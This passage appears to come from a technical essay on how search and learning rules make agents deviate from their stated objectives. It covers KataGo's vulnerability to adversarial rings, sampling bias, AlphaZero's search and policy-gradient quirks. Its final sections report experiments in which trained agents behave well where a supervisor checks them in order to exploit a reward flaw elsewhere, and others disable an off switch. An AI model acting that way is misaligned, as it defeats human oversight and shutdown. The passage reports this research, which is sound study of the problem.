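| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, first attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
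| KataGo after nine rounds, second attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, second attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Several of these rates are rough, since the tests with a million and ten million positions had only 50 games each and the one with 100,000 had 40. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of those games. With extra search, the program trained for nine rounds almost completely defeated the second attacker, but even with far more search it lost to another attacker 42 per cent of the time. Success against one attacker is therefore little evidence that a program will withstand another.

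Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. The new attackers mostly used rings of a slightly different shape or size, which human players find no harder to handle. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular rings but not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and suspect that the programs are vulnerable because they train by playing against themselves. Two copies with the same blind spot seldom exploit it.

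Self-play also affects what the estimates mean. KataGo's network learns to predict who wins when KataGo plays itself, so it estimates the chance of beating an equally strong opponent. This may have mattered in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he started the deciding game with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, although many experts had thought even one win in the series would be a success. Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. One would expect this of a program that plays as if its opponent will find every refutation, but it is only one player's impression. He won the deciding game by concentrating on territory, and the report doesn't mention rings.

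In July 2026 KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. In August they began moving the main training run to them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable, so the change alone is unlikely to remove the blind spot. Testing the new networks properly would require training new attackers against them, since even the 2023 networks could beat the original attacker.

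## Sampled futures and Monte Carlo tree search

A planner can also estimate expected reward by drawing some futures at random from its model and averaging their rewards, rather than considering every future the model allows. The average approaches the model's expected reward as the sample grows. But a small sample will often miss a rare outcome, and the agent will then ignore that outcome when it plans, however much it matters.

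### Losses that never turn up in the sample

Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 10,000 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.999 − 10, or about −9, so the ideal maximiser refuses it. An agent that averages 100 sampled outcomes sees no loss with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. It then values the gamble at 1 and accepts. If the sample includes a loss, the average is below −99 and the agent refuses.

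The agent's estimate is unbiased because the few very low estimates balance the many that are too high. But the agent still chooses wrongly 90 per cent of the time, and it loses an average of about 8 in value per decision. With 1,000 draws it would still accept 37 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 it would almost never accept.

With 100 draws, making the loss a thousand times larger would not change how often the agent accepts, because its sample would still usually contain no loss. The same agent also turns down worthwhile gambles that rarely pay off. A ticket that costs 1 and pays 10,000 with probability 0.001 is worth buying, but 90 per cent of the agent's 100-draw samples contain no win. Someone who watched many such choices would predict them better by assuming that the agent cares about the typical outcome rather than the average.

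The optimiser's curse makes this worse when the agent has several options. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 0.5 and five separate gambles of the first kind, and draws 100 outcomes from each gamble. It takes the sure 0.5 only if all five samples contain a loss, which happens about eight times in a million.

### Drawing extreme outcomes on purpose

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use this problem to explain why people seem preoccupied with extreme events. They calculate that an agent would need 51 plain samples to refuse Russian roulette 99.99 per cent of the time. It would need almost 700,000 to have even a 50 per cent chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster.

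Their alternative is *utility-weighted sampling*. The agent draws each outcome *o* with a probability proportional to *p(o)*|*u(o)*|, its real probability times the size of its utility. In the first gamble, the loss contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 and the win 0.999, so about 91 per cent of draws are losses. To make up for this, the agent gives each draw a weight of 1/|*u(o)*| and takes a weighted average:

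$$\hat U=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{|u(o_j)|}$$

The table applies this to the first gamble, worth −9, and to a milder one, worth about 0.5, that loses only 500 with the same probability. The ideal maximiser refuses the first and accepts the second.

| Sampling method | Draws | Accepts the gamble that can lose 10,000 | Accepts the gamble that can lose 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
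| Plain | 9 | 99% | 99% |
| Plain | 101 | 90% | 90% |
| Utility-weighted, with correction | 9 | under 0.1% | 85% |
| Utility-weighted, with correction | 101 | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| Utility-weighted, no correction | 9 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| Utility-weighted, no correction | 101 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An agent that oversamples extreme outcomes without correcting for this becomes far too cautious about rare losses, and drawing more samples makes it even more cautious. By the same logic, it would be too eager to pursue rare, large gains.

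With few draws, even these weights give only a partial correction. With nine draws from the first gamble, there is a 42 per cent chance that all nine are losses. If they are, the agent values the gamble at −10,000 and would pay almost 10,000 for insurance against a risk worth only 9. To remove this bias, it could multiply each utility by the exact ratio of the outcome's real probability to its sampling probability, and average the results. But calculating that ratio requires adding up *p(o)*|*u(o)*| over all outcomes, which is about as hard as calculating the expected value itself. Lieder and colleagues accept the bias because their estimates vary much less from sample to sample. This lower variance is worth the bias when deciding whether to play Russian roulette, but not when buying insurance.

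Lieder and colleagues also asked 100 people, 22 of whom failed attention checks, how many American adults had experienced certain events in 2015. People tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when they judged the event to be more extreme (a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events). This fits the theory, but some of the most extreme events, such as murder, are also rare and heavily reported, which could produce the same pattern.

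Other experiments suggest that people make both kinds of error. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) found that people who learned from experience gave too little weight to rare outcomes and too much to extreme ones. The neglect of rare outcomes was the considerably larger effect. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), people drew rare outcomes too often from lopsided distributions, and their errors shrank when they could draw more samples.

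### How UCT works

An agent that plans many steps ahead must also decide which futures to sample. Drawing every move at random would spend most of the effort on moves that no sensible player would make. *Monte Carlo tree search* instead uses the results so far to decide where to look next. Its best-known form is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and which MC-AIXI-CTW used in an adapted form. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe three steps that the program repeats until its time runs out:

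1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, which is the move's average result so far plus a bonus for moves that it has seldom tried: $$\bar Q(a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$ Here *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n_a* the number of those visits that took move *a*, and *c* a constant that sets how much the program explores. At the opponent's turns, the program scores moves from the opponent's side.
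2. *Evaluation.* On reaching a new position, the program adds it to the tree and estimates its value, for instance by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a neural network.
3. *Backing up.* The program includes the result in the running average of every position on the path.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has had 80 of them and averages 0.6, and move B has had 20 and averages 0.5. With *c* = 1, their scores are 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84 and 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next visit goes to B. If that visit scores 0, B's average falls to 0.476. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

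### Averages instead of maxima

The Bellman equation sets a position's value to that of its best move, whereas UCT averages the results of the moves the search has tried. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a one-player example. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between rewards of −3 and 2. The ideal maximiser goes right and then takes the 2. If a search weights the two later endings equally, it estimates the value of going right as −0.5, so the agent goes left.

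A value of −0.5 would be correct for an agent that would toss a coin at the second choice. UCT does better, because it soon visits the option worth 2 more often than the one worth −3. But its estimate is still roughly the value of making later choices in the same proportions as the search has tried them so far. A short search therefore underrates positions in which the agent must find one good move among many bad ones.

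Averaging has the opposite effect when the opponent chooses the move. Suppose a move allows ten replies, nine that lose for the opponent and one that wins. The correct value for the agent is −1, because the opponent will play the winning reply. After one visit to each reply, the average is 0.8. If every later visit goes to the winning reply, the average falls below 0.2 after six more visits, so UCT corrects this error quickly.

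The error lasts longer if the opponent can force a win only by finding three moves in a row, each the only correct choice out of ten. Random play finds all three once in 1,000 tries on average. If the agent wins every other line, random playouts value the position at 0.998, though its true value is −1. A competent opponent will play the winning line every time, even though it is as rare in the sample as the loss in the gamble.

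### Search traps in chess

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call such a position a *search trap*. A trap is at level *k* if the opponent can force a win within *k* of their own moves. The usual way to find one is *minimax search*, which examines every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes each side plays its best move.

They first measured how common traps are in chess. In about 12 per cent of positions 47 plies into 200 grandmaster games, at least one available move led into a trap at level 5 or lower. They consider such shallow traps very unlikely in Go, because the player who controls more territory wins, so games rarely end abruptly. This difference helps explain why UCT had by then transformed computer Go but not computer chess.

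UCT was then allowed to examine as many positions as minimax had needed to find the trap. The table shows UCT's values for one chess position at each level, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

| Level of trap | Move UCT rated best | Move into the trap | Correct value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 | −1 |

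UCT rated the trap below its preferred move in all four positions, so it would have avoided every trap. But at levels 5 and 7 the gaps were only 0.010 and 0.007, each measured in a single position. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that if a program can barely distinguish a good move from a forced loss, it will often miss milder mistakes, such as losing a piece.

One possible explanation was that UCT had rarely searched the trap. To test this, a further experiment started the search inside the trap, with up to ten times as much effort as minimax had needed. UCT soon identified the level-3 trap, but its values for the deeper ones generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95 per cent of its time on positions more than seven plies deep, even though the opponent had a shorter winning line.

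These results are from 2010, before neural networks guided tree search. AlphaZero, the program described below, also backs up averages, and it reached superhuman strength in chess. A network can direct the search to the dangerous reply at once, so averaging alone does not make a program bad at tactical games. UCT and minimax can also both do well in the same game, as Ramanujan and Selman found for Mancala in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* (2011).

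Chess does seem to demand very precise play, however. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to judge which side was ahead after each possible move. In about 40 to 50 per cent of sampled positions where the player could keep the advantage, over 90 per cent of the alternatives to the best move lost it. They ignored draws and counted even a tiny advantage as a win, so the true share of positions in which only one move preserves the result is probably lower. They also built artificial games in which more search made UCT's choices worse.

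### AlphaZero's pull towards habit

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network produces a value estimate and a *prior policy* π_θ, which gives each move a probability before any search. During the search, AlphaZero selects the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where *Q(a)* is the search's value estimate for action *a*. This differs from UCT mainly in that actions with a high prior probability get a larger bonus. Afterwards AlphaZero chooses an action with a probability proportional to its number of visits.

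DeepMind's researchers designed this formula by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it maximises. They showed that the visit shares approximate the policy *y* that solves

$$\max_{y}\;\Big[\sum_a y_a\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda_N\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y_a}\Big],\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

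where |*A*| is the number of available actions. The first sum is the estimated value of the policy. The second, known as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, so departing from the prior costs less as the search goes on. The solution is

$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

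with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Rearranging the solution shows why visits approach it. In the solution, *Q(a)* + λ_N π_θ(*a*)/π̄(*a*) equals α for every action. If we replace π̄(*a*) with the visit share (1 + *n_a*)/(|*A*| + *N*), this expression becomes exactly AlphaZero's selection score. AlphaZero always visits the action with the highest score, and each visit reduces that action's bonus. The scores therefore tend to level out, and when they are all equal, the visit shares match the solution. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, every visit share would end up within (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*) of it.

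Suppose two actions have estimated values of 0.5 and 0.6 and prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Let *c* = 1.25 and hold the estimates fixed. With ten simulations, λ_N is 1.25 × √10/12, or about 0.33, and α is 0.843. The better action's share is then 0.33 × 0.1/(0.843 − 0.6), or about 14 per cent.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ_N | Share of the better action | Average value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
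| 10 | 0.329 | 14% | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 26% | 0.074 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 66% | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 89% | 0.011 |

Applying the selection rule by hand for ten simulations gives nine visits to the worse action and one to the better, which is close to the first row. The better action gets more than half the visits only after about 400 simulations. With fewer simulations than that, a program that always played the most-visited action would choose the worse one every time.

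The prior works like a habit. It summarises which actions earlier searches selected in similar positions, and a short search mostly repeats it. An observer could predict the agent's choices quite well from the prior alone after ten simulations, but would do better using the value estimates after 10,000. By the computation test, the preference for the first action is therefore a mistake about means, as long as the value estimates are accurate.

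When the value estimates are inaccurate, AlphaZero may be right to stay close to its prior. After ten simulations, the better action's estimate of 0.6 rests on a single visit, while the prior may reflect thousands of earlier games. An agent that simply took the action with the highest estimate would tend to choose actions it had overestimated, which is known as the optimiser's curse. The penalty for departing from the prior protects against this much as shrinkage does, although AlphaZero's formula does not calculate how reliable each estimate is.

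The form of the penalty also matters. It becomes infinite if the policy rules out any action to which the prior gives some probability, so the agent never completely stops choosing bad actions that the prior allows. Grill and colleagues compare it with the more common penalty, which swaps the roles of the two policies. In the example, the common penalty would give the better action 99.7 per cent at 10,000 simulations instead of 89 per cent. UCT fits the same description with a different penalty and a uniform prior, so a short UCT search tends towards trying every action equally often.

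Programs usually rescale the estimates so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The strength of the habit then depends on outcomes unrelated to the choice. Suppose the estimates in the example's tree run from 0 to 1, and the search then finds an action elsewhere in the tree with an estimate of −10. Rescaling shrinks the gap between the two original actions from 0.1 to about 0.009, and at 10,000 simulations the better action would get only 23 per cent.

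AlphaZero trains its network to predict the share of search visits each action receives, so the result of one search becomes the prior for later ones. If the network learned each result perfectly and the value estimates stayed at 0.5 and 0.6, ten simulations per round would raise the better action's share from 10 per cent to 14, then 18, then 24, and past one half in the seventh round. A small search budget can therefore delay improvement without preventing it, provided the search estimates the better action's value correctly.

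### Experiments with the exact solution

In 2020, Grill and colleagues tested whether replacing visit counts with the exact solution π̄ helps. They modified a small version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. The modified program used π̄ to choose actions, guide the search and train the network.

On the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has up to 18 actions, the modified program scored much higher than the original when each ran five simulations per move. With so few simulations, most actions get no visits, and the visit shares are a crude guide to what the search has found. The two programs scored about the same with about 24 or more simulations. On four simulated robot tasks, the modified program scored well above the original on one (644 points to 533) and about the same on the others, though each figure comes from only three training runs.

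Here the agent earned more reward, its stated objective, by maximising its surrogate objective more exactly. However, both programs kept the penalty that pulls the agent towards the prior, so comparing them does not show whether the penalty itself is useful.

### Later versions of the penalty

Once researchers knew that the selection formula implied a penalty, they could choose the penalty deliberately. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, gives a recipe for turning other exploration bonuses into versions that use a prior. One of his formulas replaces AlphaZero's bonus with

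$$c_1\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\hat\sigma_a\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n_a}+c_2\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\ln N}{1+n_a}$$

where σ̂_*a* is the standard deviation of the results seen so far for action *a*. The search then spends more visits on actions whose results vary, since their averages are less certain.

The new bonus helps the search learn, but it also shifts visits towards more variable actions. For example, two actions might have equal estimates and equal priors, but standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1. With Weichart's starting values of *c*₁ = √2 and *c*₂ = 3, the penalised solution at 10,000 simulations gives the more variable action a share of about 67 per cent. An agent that acted in proportion to its visits would seem risk-seeking, although its stated objective ranks the two actions equally.

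Rare outcomes are still a problem for such a formula. Until the first jackpot appears, an action that nearly always loses 1 has a measured deviation of zero, so only the second term of the bonus makes the search try it again.

Weichart tested his formulas on simple slot-machine problems, artificial trees and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They generally did as well as or better than the versions that ignore variance, without noticeably more computing time. In MinAtar, the variance-aware formula beat AlphaZero's on two games with random events and roughly matched it on the deterministic ones. He measured the trained networks without search, so the scores show that the new formula produced better training data, but not how an agent would behave if it acted directly on the visit counts.

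Frankston and Howard instead use Grill and colleagues' exact solution at every position in the tree, working back from the last positions to the first. In their one-player example, with an even prior and about 1,000 simulations, this removes most of the error from averaging. The −3 gets a probability of only 0.4 per cent at the second choice, so the agent values going right at 1.98 and chooses it 98.4 per cent of the time.

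Their program also sets the number of simulations for each action in advance, in proportion to the prior. This lets the network evaluate many positions at once. For a single Othello position with 1,024 simulations, the search took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. In the three games they tested, networks trained this way matched ordinary ones in about a third of the training time.

The drawback is that the search's findings can't change where it looks. If the prior gives a winning move a probability of 0.001, a search with 100 simulations has only about a one-in-ten chance of examining it. If the search misses the move, the program assigns it a probability of zero. The prior therefore limits which actions the agent considers, and the agent can miss a trap whose refutation the network rates as unlikely until the search is large enough to include that refutation.

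## Learning rules that follow another objective, or none

AlphaZero's search formula maximises an objective, which Grill and colleagues were able to work out. Some popular learning rules follow no objective, while others maximise reward in an environment that differs from the real one.

### Policy gradients

Q-learning derives its policy from the values it has learned, whereas *policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest. This direction is the *gradient*, which lists the objective's slope with respect to each parameter.

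Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which pays 3, and action B, which pays 1. A single parameter θ sets the probability of A at *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected reward is 1 + 2*p*, and its slope with respect to θ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). An agent that doesn't know the rewards can't calculate this slope, but it can estimate it by trying both actions. The *policy gradient theorem* extends the method to many steps. If *J_γ* is the expected discounted reward from the start of an episode, then

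$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\psi(s_t,a_t)\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here ψ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and *Q_γ* is the discounted reward the agent can expect after that action under its current policy. In the example, ψ is 1 − *p* for A and −*p* for B. The average update is *p*(1 − *p*) × 3 − (1 − *p*)*p* × 1 = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the correct slope.

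### The missing discount

The theorem discounts twice. *Q_γ* discounts each reward by its delay after the action, and γ^*t* discounts a decision's whole contribution by how late in the episode it comes. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 gets less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first decision, so the agent learns very little about the later parts of a long task. *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) reports that most algorithms drop the factor γ^*t* because they perform poorly with it. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020) found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library left out the factor, and that only one of the eight original papers pointed this out.

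Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function, although it still looks like a gradient and researchers have often described it as one. If it were the gradient of a function, that function would be like the height of a landscape, and the total climb between two points would be the same by every route.

Their example has two choices. The agent first continues, with probability *p*₁, or stops. If it continues, it then collects a reward of 1, with probability *p*₂, or gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter. The shortened updates are

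$$F_1=\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\qquad F_2=p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)$$

Suppose γ = 0.5 and both probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If *p*₁ rises first, the updates along the way add up to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. If *p*₂ rises first, they add up to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.36. If these updates were the slopes of an objective, both totals would equal the change in that objective from start to finish. The totals differ, so no such objective exists. With γ = 1, both orders give 0.6. The formal proof compares the two orders for tiny steps, using the fact that the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function.

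This agent still learns well. Both updates are always positive, so the agent becomes increasingly likely to continue and collect the reward. An update can improve an objective without being its gradient, and a trained agent can have a clear effective goal even if its learning rule followed no objective.

### Exact updates that lead to the worst policy

Nota and Thomas's other counterexample is much more damaging. The agent makes two choices that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability *p* of action 1 for both. The third reward depends on the second choice.

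| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first choice | 1 | −1 |
| After the second choice | −2 | 2 |
| One step later | 100 | −100 |

Always taking action 1 earns 99 in total, and always taking action 2 earns −99. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and action 1 is still better because it earns 1 rather than −1. The agent should therefore learn action 1 under either objective.

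The shortened update with γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward of each choice but gives both choices full weight. The first choice contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*) and the second −4*p*(1 − *p*), so the total is −2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative for every *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* starts at 0.5 and the step size is 1, *p* falls to 0.38, then to 0.27, and approaches 0. Sampling error does not cause this, because the updates are exact.

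In this case the update does follow an objective, because with one parameter every continuous update is the slope of some function. Here that function is the sum of the first two rewards, 1 − 2*p*. The agent therefore pursues a definite goal, but neither objective describes it.

Nota and Thomas argue that the example is less contrived than it may seem. It requires the agent to use the same probability for both choices, but they say agents often have to share a policy between states, either because they can't tell the states apart or because they use function approximation. The example also sets γ to the extreme value of 0, but they say similar failures can occur when γ is 0.99 or higher. For instance, if 500 uneventful steps separate each reward from the next, the shortened update with γ = 0.99 still leads to action 2, although action 1 remains better with or without discounting.

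In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas explain that their theorem covers only updates that use exact values and fresh experience from the current policy, in tasks that end. Several of the eight algorithms reuse old data, add further terms or maximise a temporary objective for each batch, so the theorem does not show that these complete algorithms lack an objective. The shortcut also works well in many applications, and Nota and Thomas say the reason is still an open question.

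### How far the shortcut departs from total reward

Part of the explanation may be that the shortened update is close to the gradient of undiscounted reward when γ is high. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, shows that one can write the undiscounted objective *J* as a weighted sum of discounted values:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,V_\gamma(s),\qquad d_\gamma(s)=\Pr(s_0=s)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(s_t=s)$$

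Changing the policy changes both the values *V_γ* and the weights *d_γ*, which depend on how often the agent visits each state. The shortened update leaves out only the change in the weights. The omitted term contains the factor 1 − γ, so Nota can prove that the bias is at most a constant times 1 − γ.

In the three-reward example, the true undiscounted gradient is 198*p*(1 − *p*) and the shortened update is (200γ − 2)*p*(1 − *p*), so the bias is 200(1 − γ)*p*(1 − *p*). The agent learns action 1 for any γ above 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the update is about 1 per cent too small.

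But the constant in the bound can be very large, because it grows with the number of states, the largest possible total reward and how much the policy affects which states the agent visits. In the version with 500 steps between rewards, the update points the wrong way even though 1 − γ is only 0.01. The bound is therefore much more reassuring for short tasks than for long ones.

Nota also proves that an agent can remove the bias gradually. If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the step size shrinks, the slope of undiscounted reward converges to zero. Nota describes the result as a locally optimal policy, but the slope can also be zero on a plateau, and a better policy may exist elsewhere.

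Thomas and colleagues suggest another objective, the average of the discounted value *V_γ* over the states the agent visits, and ask whether the usual algorithms are better understood as maximising it. The algorithms do so only roughly at best, because the shortened update again ignores the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. An engineer who knows the reward, the discount factor and the update rule may therefore still be unable to name one quantity that training increases.

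### Delusional bias

Q-learning can also go wrong when one formula has to produce the values for every state. The updates pick the best next action for each state separately, without checking whether any policy the formula can represent would take all of these actions. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call this problem *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

Suppose a robot meets two junctions, and its formula can represent only policies that turn the same way at both.

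| First junction | Second junction | Reward | Available to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 10 | No |
| Right | Not reached | 3 | Yes |
| Left | Left | 1 | Yes |

Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to turning left at the first junction, because turning right at the second would then earn 10. If the robot therefore turns left at the first junction, it must also turn left at the second, and it gets 1 instead of 3. The 10 is the correct value of a plan that the robot can't carry out, whereas the overestimates from the optimiser's curse come from noise.

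The updates can also undermine each other. If the value estimates for the two junctions share parameters, raising the value of turning left at the first may also raise it at the second. The robot may then stop preferring to turn right at the second junction, even though that preference was the reason for the original increase. *ConQUR* (2020) describes a small example from Lu and colleagues in which this happens. The best representable policy is worth 0.5, but Q-learning can settle only on a compromise worth 0.3. More experience would not help, because the updates balance at that compromise.

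Lu and colleagues propose storing each value together with the choices it depends on. In the junction example, the learner would record that a left turn is worth 10 only if the robot turns right next, and 1 if it turns left next. It could then rule out the 10 as inconsistent and choose the right turn, worth 3. They prove that this method removes delusional bias and that the number of records grows only polynomially.

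Policy-gradient methods avoid this mistake because they evaluate the policy the agent follows. *PC-PG* (2020) constructs an environment in which such a method provably finds a good policy even though the method's features describe the environment poorly. According to the paper, there is no apparent reason to expect a similar guarantee for methods like Q-learning in this environment.

Value learning sometimes never settles. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) cites a proof that a related method can oscillate for ever, and adds that this can happen even when the formula can represent the best policy. Convergence is a problem for Q-learning even with simple linear formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) explains that the updates do not generally bring different estimates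 closer together, mainly because the agent explores with one policy while the update assumes another.

If the policy keeps changing, what the agent seems to want depends partly on when the engineers stop training it. If the policy settles on a compromise like the one worth 0.3, we can still find a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for any policy. But the agent arrived at that policy because of how its parameters are connected, which is a poor reason to say it wants the result.

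### Q-learning and Sarsa on the edge of a cliff

Two learning rules can have the same reward, no function approximation and plenty of experience, and still produce different behaviour. *Sarsa* is Q-learning with one change. Instead of the value of the best next action, its update uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next:

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

In a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent picks a random move 10 per cent of the time to explore. With Q-learning, the agent learns the short path along the edge and sometimes falls off. With Sarsa, it learns a longer path away from the cliff and gets more reward during training.

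Suppose that on an edge square the best move is worth −10, the move over the cliff −110, and the other two moves −12 each. Q-learning values the square at −10. Sarsa includes the agent's exploratory moves in its average, so it values the square at 0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−110) = −12.6. Over ten such squares, the agent has about a 22 per cent chance of falling, so a detour of a few steps is well worth taking.

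The Sarsa agent's detour reflects the conditions in which it learned as well as its goal. Both agents have the same reward function, but only the Sarsa agent counts its own random moves. An observer could mistake the resulting detour for a fear of heights or a dislike of risk. If the designers slowly reduced exploration to zero, both agents would learn the edge path. If they switched it off suddenly and stopped training, the Sarsa agent would keep taking its detour and earn less than the other agent.

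### Agents whose actions someone overrides

A human supervisor can also make an agent's actions differ from the ones it chose. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these shutdowns as part of its task, carrying boxes yields only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside.

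"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again, as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to try every action. Sarsa does not, because it learns from the actions the supervisor imposes. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa update its values with an action drawn from its own policy, instead of the imposed one, when the supervisor intervenes.

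In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to other kinds of override, including damage to a robot's motors. They call Sarsa *virtual Sarsa* when it uses its own intended next action and *empirical Sarsa* when it uses the executed action. They also study *evolution strategies*, which try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward.

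In one experiment, an agent chooses to work either in a simulation or in reality, and a random switch sends it to the other place 10 per cent of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules.

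| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8.

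Q-learning assigns a value of 3 to exploiting the flaw in reality, because the action earns 3 when the agent gets to carry it out. It assigns the −3 to the abort action, which the agent would never choose. Its values therefore don't reflect how often the supervisor steps in. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent.

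Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality usually leads to an abort, so it avoids reality. Once there, however, it compares actions as if it could carry them out, and still tries to exploit the flaw. It therefore has an incentive to avoid states where someone will override it, but none to make its current action look acceptable. Its objective may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example where the supervisor overrides an action only if the agent is certain to take it. That action looks best as long as the agent sometimes does something else, but not once the agent always takes it.

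An agent trained with evolution strategies has both incentives, because the method compares only whole policies and their total rewards. This is the only method here that maximises the stated objective. The resulting agent behaves well in the simulation so that the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Someone who watched it only in the simulation would conclude that its goal was to complete the task.

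In this experiment, then, only one of the four algorithms trains an agent that maximises its reward. The Q-learning agent is still quite predictable. Its behaviour fits the description that it wants reward and wrongly assumes its choices take effect, and also the description that it wants the reward its choices would earn if they did. The information test doesn't distinguish the two either, because the learning rule has no way to use a message about the supervisor.

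Ignoring overrides can be undesirable. Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms on two grid tasks. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the switch alone, although virtual Sarsa's behaviour with the switch fluctuated late in training. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

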